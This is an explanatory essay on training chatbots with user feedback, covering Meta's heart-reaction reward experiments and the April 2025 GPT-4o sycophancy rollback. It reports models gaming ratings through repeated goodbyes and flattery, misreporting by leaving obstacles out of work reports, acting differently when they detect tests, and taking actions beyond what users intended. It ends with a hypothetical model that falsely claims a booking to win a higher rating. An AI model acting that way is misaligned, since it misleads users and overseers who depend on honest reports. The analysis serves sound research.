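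These users wanted something from a single conversation, but feedback can also affect other people. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) shows that users with only ordinary access to a chatbot and its rating buttons can durably change a model that everyone shares, even when their feedback is mixed with honest feedback. Collecting more ratings corrects for careless raters, but not reliably for those who are deliberately trying to change the model.

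### Why it still makes sense to ask users

The usual alternative is to pay annotators, but they have biases too. The agreement bias in Anthropic's dataset came from crowdworkers. Annotators also judge answers to requests they didn't make. If someone asks for a summary of a lease, an annotator will probably prefer the thorough one, while the user may only want to know whether she can keep a dog.

Liu and colleagues' experiments give a rough idea of how much the user knows that an outsider doesn't. They compared LMSYS answers that had drawn a complaint with the same model's next attempt, using a reward model as the judge. The second attempt won 58 percent of the time when the judge was given the complaint, but only 25 percent when it wasn't. An annotator who sees only the original request is in the same position as the judge without the complaint, and would often pick the answer the user had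 already rejected.

Part of this difference is unavoidable, because a reply to "now label the y-axis" looks odd as a reply to the original request. The extra information in the complaint was also hard to use. Liu and colleagues had a stronger model write one new answer using the complaint and another without it. The answer that used the complaint won only 48 percent of the time, even when the judge could see the complaint.

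Complaints mostly seem to be about real shortcomings rather than refusals. In the conversations that Liu and colleagues sampled, fewer than 3 percent of responses were refusals, and the rate was about the same whether users had praised the response, complained about it or done neither. Refusals could still prompt complaints in principle, since they get low heart scores at Meta.

Thumbs-downs are probably more trustworthy than thumbs-ups. Users often approve of answers whose errors they haven't noticed or whose harm comes later, while a user who complains has usually noticed a problem. The main exception is an honest answer that the user didn't want to hear, and a company can find many of those by having someone check the answers that drew complaints. Checking the approved answers takes much more work because the user has given no hint of where to look.

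### How uneven reactions hide a drop in satisfaction

Simple arithmetic shows how much selection alone can distort. Suppose that one message in 1,000 gets a reaction, and that pleased users are five times as likely to react as displeased ones. Pleased users always press thumbs-up and displeased users always press thumbs-down. If s is the share of messages that please the user, then

share of thumbs-ups among reactions = 5s ÷ (5s + 1 − s)

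A million messages bring 1,000 reactions, which divide as follows:

| True satisfaction | Messages that displease the user | Thumbs-ups | Thumbs-downs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200,000 | 952 | 48 |
| 60% | 400,000 | 882 | 118 |

Twice as many messages now displease the user, but the share of thumbs-ups has only gone from 95 to 88 percent.

A company that knew pleased users were five times as likely to react could work back from 88 percent positive reactions to the true figure of 60 percent of messages pleasing the user. But if pleased users were only twice as likely to react, the same 88 percent would mean that 79 percent of messages pleased the user, and if both groups were equally likely to react, it would mean that 88 percent did. The company can't tell from the reactions alone which factor is right, because users who stayed silent left no rating.

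The factor can also differ between two versions of a model. Suppose a new version pleases users 60 percent of the time, as the old one did, but ends its answers with a cheerful line that makes pleased users seven times as likely to react as displeased ones. The share of thumbs-ups rises from 88 to 91 percent, as it would if true satisfaction had risen from 60 to 68 percent. The new version would win an A/B test decided by that share.

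## Meta's experiment with heart reactions as a reward

Meta has published the most detailed public account of what happens to a satisfaction signal from a live product when a company trains on it. Han and colleagues built a classifier, P[Love], to predict the probability that a response gets a Love Reaction (a heart), and checked its predictions against live tests of ten models. Then they trained three versions of Meta AI that differed only in how much P[Love] counted in the reward, and gave each version to a random group of users.

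### Why Meta chose hearts

Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was plentiful, clearly positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction. Users give only one heart per thousand messages, but Meta AI has enough traffic to make up for it. Han and colleagues admit that choosing a signal often starts with "vibes," and say they check the choice later by looking at models built with it.

To test the link to long-term satisfaction, Meta's researchers looked at which new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. Users whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8 percent higher odds of staying. The same difference in thumbs-ups went with 5 percent higher odds, and in thumbs-downs with 7 percent lower odds. The analysis controlled for factors including how many prompts people sent on the first day and how often they generated images. If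 30 percent of users normally stay, 8 percent higher odds would mean that 31.6 percent stay.

This is only a correlation. People who give hearts on their first day may be friendlier or already fond of the chatbot, and might have stayed anyway. The effect would also be tiny at realistic rates of heart reactions. If the share of hearts means the share of messages that got one, 10 percentage points is a hundred times the average rate. Even if hearts caused people to stay, the same regression would predict that the largest gain in Meta's experiment, 0.028 percentage points, would increase the odds of staying by about 0.02 percent.

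*Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) provides further evidence that the choice of signal affects a chatbot's behavior. The study used 3.1 million replies from BlenderBot, an older Meta chatbot, to train classifiers for several implicit signals. Each classifier then picked the best of 20 candidate replies. Picking the reply most likely to get any answer raised the share of controversial replies from 17 to 24.5 percent, possibly because provoking people makes them more likely to write back. Picking the reply most likely to get a joyful answer of at least five words lowered the share to 8.5 percent, and crowdworkers preferred those replies to the original chatbot's.

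A heart reaction is more like a joyful reply from the user than like just any reply, so it seems a reasonable reward for a company that wants a pleasant chatbot. But Pang and colleagues warn that a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects, such as social injustice or a user's bad day.

### What P[Love] could predict

P[Love] is based on an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's language model Llama 3. It takes as input up to ten turns of a conversation, the user's latest prompt and the response. Han and colleagues tested it on 5,000 conversations that took place after those in its training data. It scored 0.85, which means that it rates a randomly chosen response with a heart higher than a randomly chosen one without 85 percent of the time. P[Love] did not rate longer responses much higher than shorter ones.

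However, these comparisons are mostly between different conversations, so a classifier can do well by detecting that one user is chatting with a companion and another is fixing a spreadsheet. Training a policy requires telling a better response from a worse one to the same prompt, which is harder.

Han and colleagues studied this problem using a public Anthropic dataset of response pairs. They randomly discarded one response from each pair, labeled the other as good or bad, and trained a reward model on these single responses. Its accuracy at picking the better response in new pairs was only 3 percent lower than that of a model trained on complete pairs. But this test was easier than learning from Meta's logs, where the prompt helps predict the label because some kinds of conversation get many more hearts than others. In the test, the prompt was no help in predicting the label because the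 responses were discarded at random.

Because users seldom give a heart to a refusal, P[Love] also gives low scores to some correct refusals. The researchers tried using a small safety classifier to filter such examples out of the training data, but this barely helped. They left the examples in and relied on a separate safety reward to counteract the bias.

The best evidence for P[Love] comes from ten versions of Meta's model, none of which Meta had directly optimized for hearts. For each version, the researchers averaged P[Love] over its responses to the same 10,000 prompts and compared this average with the change in the rate of heart reactions in an A/B test. The correlation was 0.95. Ten versions is a small sample, but the lower end of the usual 95 percent confidence interval is still about 0.8. Meta redacted the numbers on the plot, so outsiders can't tell how much the versions differed.

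Han and colleagues recommend P[Love] for release gating because of this result. They found some other signals harder to predict, such as retention, which depends on much more than any one response.

### Training with three different weights

The three test versions started from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. In each training step, the model wrote four responses to a prompt, a reward model picked the best one, and the researchers updated the model toward that choice. Training ran for about 10,000 steps with a batch size of 128 and a KL penalty. P[Love] scored responses to prompts from real users, while the safety reward model scored responses to a separate set of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers.

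The table shows the three versions by their weight on hearts. The change in heart rate comes from the live A/B test, in which each version answered at least a million prompts. The helpfulness, safety and P[Love] figures come from fixed sets of prompts.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
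| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Unnecessary refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Users gave hearts to very few responses from either version, so the 28 percent gain was small in absolute terms. The original version got about 1,000 hearts per million prompts, and the version with the highest weight got about 1,280.

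The margins of error run from 187 to 374 extra hearts per million for the higher weight, and from 7 to 187 for the lower one. These margins are too optimistic because they treat every prompt as independent, but Meta assigned users rather than individual prompts to versions, and one enthusiastic user can give many hearts. The 28 percent gain would remain statistically significant after a large correction, but the 9.7 percent gain might not, since it would lose significance if the true variance were about 17 percent higher than assumed.

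P[Love] had predicted somewhat larger gains, with its average score rising by 18 percent at the lower weight and 33 percent at the higher one. Both figures are within the live results' margins of error, so P[Love] was still a decent predictor of hearts for models trained to score well on it.

Han and colleagues report that as hearts increased, helpfulness scores fell by 4 percent at the lower weight and 16 percent in the most heavily optimized version. The scores have no natural zero, so the Bradley-Terry formula, which converts a score gap into a win rate, gives a better idea of the size of the drop than these percentages do. If the gap of 0.25 points were the same for every prompt, the original version would beat the most heavily optimized one about 56 percent of the time. It would beat the lower-weight version just under 52 percent of the time.

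In their introduction, though, the researchers write that hearts rose by up to 28 percent "while maintaining helpfulness and safety." The version with the 28 percent gain had the larger drop in helpfulness. They prefer the version with the lower weight, which they say strikes a healthy balance.

Safety got slightly worse, with violations rising by about an eighth at both the lower and the higher weight. At the lower weight the model also refused fewer harmless requests, as expected if training on hearts made it less willing to refuse in general. At the higher weight, however, unnecessary refusals were nearly back to their original level while violations were still high. Han and colleagues also suggest a simpler reason: training devoted to hearts is not available for the other goals. They give no margins of error for the safety figures, so some of these differences may be noise.

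### More goodbyes and fewer questions

The most obvious side effect was that the model kept saying goodbye, most often when the prompt was unclear. In one conversation, a user typed gibberish several times, and the most heavily optimized version answered almost every message with a farewell.

The goodbyes probably came from users' habit of ending conversations with a heart. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get a heart as the average message. A farewell was mostly a sign that the conversation had gone well, but P[Love] gave it a high score wherever it appeared. The model could therefore raise its reward by saying goodbye early.

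Han and colleagues list visible reward hacking for the higher-weight version but not for the lower-weight one, which did not repeat its goodbyes. This distinction looks less clear in the other figures, where most of the increase in "bye" had already happened at the lower weight. In one example, a user greeted the lower-weight version in the middle of a conversation, and it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day.

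Both optimized versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Many users probably didn't need some of these, such as "How can I help you further?" at the end of every answer, but a question can also be the most useful part of a response. When a user said their day was going badly, the original version ended by asking what was on their mind. The optimized version dropped that question and offered a list of support resources.

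The extra goodbyes probably explain only a small part of the 28 percent increase in hearts. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 percent, or about 2.1 percentage points. If each additional goodbye doubled a response's chance of getting a heart, the overall heart rate would rise by about 2.1 percent, which accounts for about 2 of the 28 points, or 21 of the 280 extra hearts per million. Even if "bye" made a heart five times as likely, it would explain only about 8 points. The contribution may also be below 2 points, since a goodbye in response to "hello" is probably less appealing than one at the end of a good conversation.

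So the visible hack explains only a small part of the gain. The most likely source of the rest is the model's tone. A sentiment classifier rated the optimized responses as more positive, and the researchers noticed that they were more cheerful and had more exclamation marks. Response length hardly changed, so it can't explain much. But the experiment did not vary tone separately from the general habit of closing conversations, which includes farewells without the word "bye," such as "take care," so the exact share of each is unknown.

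This matters because a company can easily search for "bye" and penalize it, but a warmer tone is harder to judge. Some users may enjoy the warmth, and their extra hearts would then reflect real satisfaction at that moment. But more hearts don't necessarily mean that people thought the answer itself was better, since a friendlier tone did not clearly raise quality ratings in Cheng and colleagues' experiment.

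### Where the hearts came from

The increase was largest in role-playing, relationship support, and casual chat or companionship, which were also the kinds of conversation where hearts were most common in the training data. P[Love] seems to have learned what people like in a companion, and the model became better at providing it.

For casual chat, that may be fine. Relationship support is more worrying, since a cheerful reply can please someone and still give them bad advice. The study can't show whether users benefited, because it has no later ratings from them and no check of whether the advice worked out. The helpfulness score fell, and it is the closest thing the study has to an independent judgment of the answers.

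The A/B test results also don't include retention, although it was one of the main reasons for choosing hearts. Han and colleagues say the goodbyes might trade long-term engagement for short-term approval, but they report no long-term follow-up that could confirm this. They name retention and trust as signals to explore in future work.

### Later work on user signals

Another team at Meta was more cautious. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people can create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team's goal was engagement, so they had good reason to want user signals to work. They trained classifiers for hearts, thumbs-ups, thumbs-downs, written feedback, and whether the user wrote again within ten minutes.

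They decided that such classifiers are unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, much as Meta AI's users did with hearts. They also tended to give it to the final answer rather than to a clarifying question. A classifier trained on these reactions therefore favored long answers over questions. This may help explain why the models trained on hearts asked fewer clarifying questions.

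Nie and colleagues also found that the share of positive reactions varied a lot between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a classifier could predict reactions well by recognizing the use. It could also rely on the user's mood in earlier messages and give too little weight to the latest response. These findings come from a small study, and the paper doesn't report how large each bias was.

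The team kept only the classifiers for thumbs-ups and continued conversations, and used them to help choose responses for the training data. The main reward came from a model trained on paid annotators' choices, but that model had problems too. On prompts from users, it preferred version 12's responses to the previous version's 70.7 percent of the time, which is unusually high, yet the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9 percent in the A/B test. The team now treats a preference rate above 65 percent as a warning sign.

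One of their experiments may also help explain the repeated goodbyes. They removed all emojis from responses before the reward model scored them, so that emojis could not earn a reward. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training, apparently because the model copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation. If the model copies farewells in the same way, one early "bye" could make the next one more likely even without extra reward.

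Outside Meta, *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea from one reaction to 39 signals. Its model, developed for Slingshot AI's mental health chatbot Ash, predicts signals such as whether the user will gain an insight, complain, or come back within several days. The developer can weight each signal positively or negatively, so a response likely to make the user withdraw loses points even if the user says thank you.

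Zhu and colleagues tried different reward weights in conversations with simulated users, and a separate model estimated whether each user would return. Rewarding predicted return visits worked poorly because the prediction barely differed between candidate responses. Rewarding only the user's agreement achieved 95 percent of the gain in estimated retention that a mix of 26 signals did. But versions that rewarded users' warmth toward the chatbot also made the simulated users write shorter messages. These users showed fewer signs of distress, which the researchers attributed to their disclosing less rather than feeling better. Someone who looked only at retention and distress would have thought the chatbot had improved.

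The combined reward was safer, but the results also depended on how the team used it. When they used it only to choose among responses the model had already written, the results were mostly good. When they used it for reinforcement learning, the average response grew from 116 to 253 words without gaining much content, and simulated users disengaged more often. For the version they gave to real users, they trained the model on pairs of its own high- and low-scoring responses. They report that it improved long-term retention in a live A/B test.

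## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a flattering version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later. Meta had tested its use of heart reactions on randomly chosen users, but nobody has published a controlled experiment on what went wrong with GPT-4o. The evidence consists of OpenAI's own posts and newspaper reports that rely heavily on unnamed employees.

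### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality." Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential." This example comes from *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

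Flattery was not the only problem. OpenAI says the model also validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions given to the model before each conversation, to reduce the damage quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to Fortune, Altman posted on Tuesday afternoon that the rollback was complete for free users and that he hoped it would be finished for paying users later that day. OpenAI published a short explanation on April 29 and a longer one on May 2.

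### The new reward

OpenAI's April 29 post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. According to the May 2 post, the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, fresher data, and improvements to memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. One change added a reward computed from thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its "primary reward signal," which had been limiting sycophancy. The post does not describe that signal or give any reward weights.

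OpenAI also says that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but such changes can still produce a bad result together. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest answer 0.4 points above a flattering one, and the thumbs reward scores the flattering one 1 point higher but has a weight of only 0.3. The honest answer still scores 0.1 points higher overall. Now suppose another change to training narrows the gap in the primary reward to 0.25 points. Without the thumbs reward, the honest answer scores 0.25 points higher. With both changes, it scores 0.05 points lower, and training starts to push toward flattery. A team that tested the two changes separately would have seen the honest answer score higher each time.

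The two posts differ slightly on how new the use of thumbs feedback was. The first describes it as a regular part of how OpenAI shapes its models, while the second calls the thumbs reward an addition. Both can be true if OpenAI had previously used the feedback in some other way, such as to choose training examples.

### How much the thumbs data contributed

OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and says only that each change "may have played a part." Neither post reports an ablation, which means retraining a model without one ingredient to see what that ingredient did. Meta's three training runs, which differed only in the weight on hearts, come close to one. For the April update, it is unknown how much of the sycophancy came from thumbs data.

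The thumbs reward's contribution to the increase in flattery may not be a single number. In a hypothetical case, the old version flatters users in 5 percent of its answers and the new one in 20 percent. Adding only the thumbs reward to the old version raises its rate to 7 percent, while removing only the thumbs reward from the new version lowers its rate to 9 percent. The reward accounts for 2 of the 15 additional points by the first comparison and 11 by the second. Both figures are correct because the reward's effect depends on the rest of the training. An ablation would still be useful, since it would show OpenAI whether dropping the thumbs reward would have been enough.

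The Times account is more definite than OpenAI's own. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's teams reviewed the ingredients of the update and traced the problem to too much weight on exchanges that users had liked. The teams may well be right, but the Times doesn't describe an ablation either.

The system prompt is another possible cause. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompt that OpenAI used with the update, and Fortune (2025) quotes an instruction in it to "try to match the user's vibe." If the text is genuine, it could explain some of the mirroring. OpenAI says that changing the prompt on Sunday night mitigated much of the harm, but this doesn't settle whether the original prompt caused it, because an instruction not to flatter can also reduce flattery that a model learned in training.

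Some of the flattery may also have come from how OpenAI picked the update. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers built many slightly different versions of GPT-4o, kept a handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, and gave those to some users in A/B tests. Four employees told the Times that users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

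This is the selection effect from the first section, which would tend to favor one of the more flattering candidates. To find out how much it mattered, OpenAI would have to compare HH with the candidates that lost, because an ablation of HH's reward would not show this.

### Local user preference optimization

OpenAI had been training GPT-4o on users' approval well before April 2025. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), published in the Wall Street Journal in December 2025, links the model's sycophancy to an internal shift toward user feedback. The main signal it describes is users' choices between two answers shown side by side, rather than their thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. ChatGPT showed users these pairs millions of times a day, and OpenAI turned their choices into a training signal. People involved in the training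 told Schechner and colleagues that the company called this "local user preference optimization," or LUPO.

One of them explained that "you are training a language model to copy the users" in these comparisons, and that you can then "max out the score." This sounds like the standard reward-model procedure from the second section, though the article doesn't describe the algorithm.

Before releasing GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI trained versions of it heavily on user signals. These versions showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two models and pick the one they prefer. LM Arena collects the same kind of judgment that LUPO optimizes, which makes the result less surprising. OpenAI's internal "win rate" came from similar comparisons. A model trained on such choices can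 score higher on both measures without getting better at anything else, so their agreement is weak evidence of a better model.

Some employees had warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe. But GPT-4o was popular with users, and engineers kept relying on the signals in later updates. A person who worked on the model described the gain in engagement as "like a 'wow' bump."

The thumbs reward in OpenAI's explanation was new in the April update, so it can help explain why HH was more sycophantic than the version before it, but not the sycophancy that was already there.

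### The version that OpenAI restored

The version that OpenAI restored in the rollback, a late-March update it called GG, was already somewhat sycophantic. Willison (2025), in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT*, noted at the time that OpenAI had announced the update in a single tweet promising better coding, more creativity and fewer emojis, and that the new version had just reached second place on LM Arena. A month later, Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was one of those updates, but OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would have lost gains in math, science and coding.

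OpenAI's posts describe the restored version as more balanced, which is presumably true compared with the April update. But the restored version already flattered users, so if the A/B tests compared the update with it, they could only show which of the two users preferred. If each update is tested only against the version before it, flattery can increase a little each time without the tests showing how far the model has drifted overall.

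The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. The withdrawn update, HH, is unlikely to account for most of these cases, because it was public for only a few days, while the conversations took place over a spring and summer when people mostly used GG or other versions of GPT-4o. How far any version caused the crises is disputed. OpenAI and others say it remains unclear whether the people affected would have become ill anyway.

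### Why the release checks did not stop it

A reward that favors flattery produces a flattering candidate model, but the model still has to get through the release process, which at OpenAI included several checks.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Math, coding, chat performance, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, also questions about suicide and health | Among the best of the candidates, according to the Times |
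| A/B tests | Thumbs, side-by-side choices, usage patterns | Users liked it |
| Expert testing | How the model feels in conversation | Some testers found it slightly off |
| Sycophancy evaluation | None in the release process | None |

The lack of a sycophancy evaluation is hard to excuse. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and the company had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. It was also researching mirroring and emotional reliance, but had not yet made that work part of its release process. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

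The expert testing, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check," came closest to catching the problem, though accounts differ on how close. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing, and some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team, which handles ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

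The Slack discussion may never have become part of the formal test results, in which case both accounts could be accurate. Retellings have made the warning stronger than the original. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* states that the team "warned against the release," but the Times reports only that the team said HH felt off.

OpenAI then had to choose between its testers' impressions and its metrics. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users in the A/B tests, and later said this was the wrong decision.

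The A/B result deserved less weight than it got, because the test partly repeated a measurement already used in training. OpenAI had rewarded the model for thumbs-ups, then looked at thumbs ratings again in the test. If users approve of flattery, a flattering model should win such a test. As a hypothetical example, suppose that one in five candidate models is too flattering, and that 90 percent of those win their A/B test, compared with 60 percent of the rest. Suppose also that expert testers object to 70 percent of the too-flattering candidates and 20 percent of the others, regardless of the A/B result.

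If the testers object, the chance that a candidate is too flattering rises from 20 to 47 percent. If it then wins the A/B test, the chance rises to 57 percent. On these assumptions, the win makes the testers' worry more likely to be correct, so a company that treats it as reassurance is misreading the evidence. The win may still reflect real improvements, since HH included more than flattery.

The reward and the gate failed separately, but both favored what users liked. If thumbs ratings had been removed from the reward, the gate would still have favored the candidate users liked best. A sycophancy test could have blocked HH, but training would have kept producing similar models, and with repeated attempts one might have passed by chance.

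It is less clear why the public disliked a model that the A/B testers had liked. OpenAI's tests used aggregate metrics, which can go up even when a minority of users are appalled. The most vocal users may also differ from the average user. And people in a small test see only their own conversations, so they can enjoy being told that their idea is brilliant without learning that the model praises bad ideas too. After the release, users could read on social media that it had also seen potential in a soggy cereal café.

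### What OpenAI promised

In its May 2 post, OpenAI committed to treating behavior problems, including hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch. It said it would do this based on proxy measurements or qualitative impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good." Under that rule, the testers' objections could have stopped HH. OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, let volunteers try some models before launch, and publish the known limitations of even small updates.

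These promises concern the gate. As for the reward, the April 29 post promised to revise how OpenAI collects and uses feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction." In August 2025 OpenAI said it had "changed how we use feedback," without explaining the change. Schechner and colleagues report that the company also said it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from becoming too powerful. Outsiders can't check either statement without knowing how much weight the reward gives to feedback.

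In the same August statement, OpenAI said it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users accomplish what they came to do. It still tracks whether they return, reasoning that people come back to a product they find useful. HH is a problem for that reasoning because users returned to it more often, which would have been an argument for releasing it. The A/B test can't have followed users for very long, and measuring return visits over many months might have produced a different result.

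OpenAI argues that its goals match its users', because people whom ChatGPT really helps will want to subscribe long term. That seems right, but people may also subscribe because they enjoy talking to a model that agrees with them, and OpenAI can't tell the two reasons apart from revenue alone.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released that month, also uses user preferences in a new way. Its router decides whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model should answer. In its launch announcement, OpenAI says it continuously trains the router on signals such as how often users prefer a response, when they switch models, and measured correctness. Such training can change the answers users get even if the models that write them stay the same. Including correctness should limit how far the router can drift toward answers that merely please users.

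### Users wanted GPT-4o back

GPT-5 was less agreeable by design, and many users hated it. They complained that it was cold, and some said they had lost a friend. OpenAI had tried to retire GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, but the backlash forced it to bring the model back, as Roytburg (2025) reported in Fortune. Altman admitted that the company had botched the launch.

In the spring, OpenAI declared a "code orange," an internal alarm, over sycophancy. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared another over competition. He wrote that the new, safer version was not connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to the Times. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5 percent more daily active users by the end of the year. Making the model less sycophantic had apparently hurt OpenAI's results on the measures it used to judge success.

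Altman said in mid-October that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues," and that ChatGPT could be friendlier again. According to Fortune (2026), the company considered some users' preference for GPT-4o's warmth when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it let users choose styles such as "friendly." Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggest that warmth and agreement can be separated, so a warmer model need not be more sycophantic. But users who ask for GPT-4o's personality may want both warmth and agreement.

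OpenAI retired GPT-4o on February 13, 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* gives declining traffic as the official reason. It also cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI officials had said in internal meetings that the model's potential for harm was difficult to contain. By then a California judge had consolidated 13 lawsuits over suicides, attempted suicides, mental breakdowns and at least one killing. Users campaigned to save the model, and a Syracuse University researcher found clear signs of emotional attachment in about 27 percent of the campaign's posts. One man credited GPT-4o with talking him out of suicide. A satisfaction score would have counted devoted users like these as successes, which may have been accurate for some of them.

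### The December 2025 memo

In early December 2025, under pressure from Google's Gemini, Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to concentrate on ChatGPT. Jacobs reports in *Sam Altman orders "code red" for ChatGPT as rival AI models* that the memo called for improvements to personalization, speed, reliability, and the range of questions the chatbot can answer. It also called for "better use of user signals." According to Schechner and colleagues, Altman said, as an example, that OpenAI "should be at the top of things like LM arena."

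The quoted parts of the memo don't establish that OpenAI is returning to the methods behind GPT-4o, though some read them that way. Tangermann writes in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats* that the company is relying more heavily on user feedback to boost engagement, even if its models become more sycophantic. But better use of feedback could also mean a more accurate reward model, or filters that remove the preference for flattery, with no more weight on users' approval than before. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing, so that ChatGPT can become warmer without becoming overly agreeable.

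The choice of LM Arena as a yardstick is more revealing, because its visitors judge an answer right after reading it and don't report back on how the advice worked out. Their votes measure momentary satisfaction (see the table in the first section), whereas OpenAI had promised in April to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. The company could pursue both, but it would need another measurement to notice when they conflict.

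### How sycophantic ChatGPT is now

OpenAI says that GPT-5 was more than two-thirds less sycophantic than its predecessor, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which cites a Wall Street Journal report of October 2026. The drop is large, but it started from a high level because the predecessor was GPT-4o. The relative figure also doesn't show how often GPT-5 was still sycophantic. The rate could have fallen from 15 percent of answers to just under 5, or from 3 percent to just under 1.

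Outside researchers have reported similar results. A study with researchers from City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. According to Digital Trends, the nonprofit AI lab Transluce also found that GPT-5.6 Sol did less to reinforce potentially delusional beliefs and foster unhealthy reliance. These are the most dangerous forms of agreement, but a model could improve greatly on them and still overpraise users' business plans.

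OpenAI added benchmarks for emotional reliance and mental health in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a supplement to the safety report that accompanies the model. The addendum reports that an October 2025 update reduced undesired responses by 65 to 80 percent. For the August 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT, which also covers mental health, OpenAI ran its safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning settings because those account for the vast majority of use. OpenAI says its newer models followed its safety policies in about 99 percent of responses in simulated long conversations about self-harm, up from 86 percent for an earlier model.

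OpenAI has also begun to test new models on real conversations before anyone uses them. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes this method, called "deployment simulation," in which researchers take actual chats with an older model and have the new model respond instead. It helped OpenAI discover that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes took actions beyond what users intended.

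The method would work well for detecting sycophancy. As in an A/B test, the requests are ones people really make, including those where they hope for reassurance. But the result doesn't depend on whether users like the answer, so flattery gives a model no advantage unless the grader also rewards it. The method's weakness is that the earlier responses in each chat came from the old model. If a new model gradually draws someone into a delusion over two hundred messages, replacing one response in an old chat is unlikely to reveal it.

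Tests also become harder to interpret as models get better at recognizing them. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of a system card from November 2026, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of noticing that it was being evaluated. A model that behaves differently when it detects a test could score well on a sycophancy test and still flatter people elsewhere. Both GPT-6.2 models were also more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. Whatever the cause, users will probably be happier with such a report than with a complete one.

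Users are divided. A journalist ran five small tests for TechRadar's *ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless*, from September 2026. In one chat she claimed that social media had made people happier, and ChatGPT replied, "I agree with part of that." In a fresh chat she claimed that it had made people lonelier, and the reply was "Broadly, yes." ChatGPT may have been leaning toward her stated opinion, or it may tend to support the second claim more strongly whatever the user thinks. Two prompts can't distinguish these explanations. A tester would have to ask about each claim many times, with some users in favor, some against and some giving no opinion.

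## How models learn to influence the users who rate them

Flattery is a mild way to get a good rating. A model can also get one by hiding a failure or by talking the user into something that feels good at first. The main evidence that training can produce such behavior comes from two 2024 experiments, one with simulated users and one with paid human evaluators. Both have weaknesses, and other researchers could not replicate part of the second.

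### Two ways to raise a rating

A user's rating depends on what they know, believe and want, and the model's answer can change all of these. Training on ratings can therefore raise the reward by improving the answer or by changing how the user judges it. A program that checks a sum can't be swayed in this way, because its result doesn't depend on the answer's tone.

Suppose a man asks an assistant to reserve a restaurant table for his anniversary, but the reservation site is down. If the assistant admits this, he is annoyed and rates it 3 out of 10. If it persuades him that dinner at home would be more romantic, he gives it a 6. If it claims to have reserved the table, he gives it a 9, because he can't see the failed attempt. Training on these ratings can reinforce the false claim even if the model makes it only now and then by chance, with no intention to deceive him.

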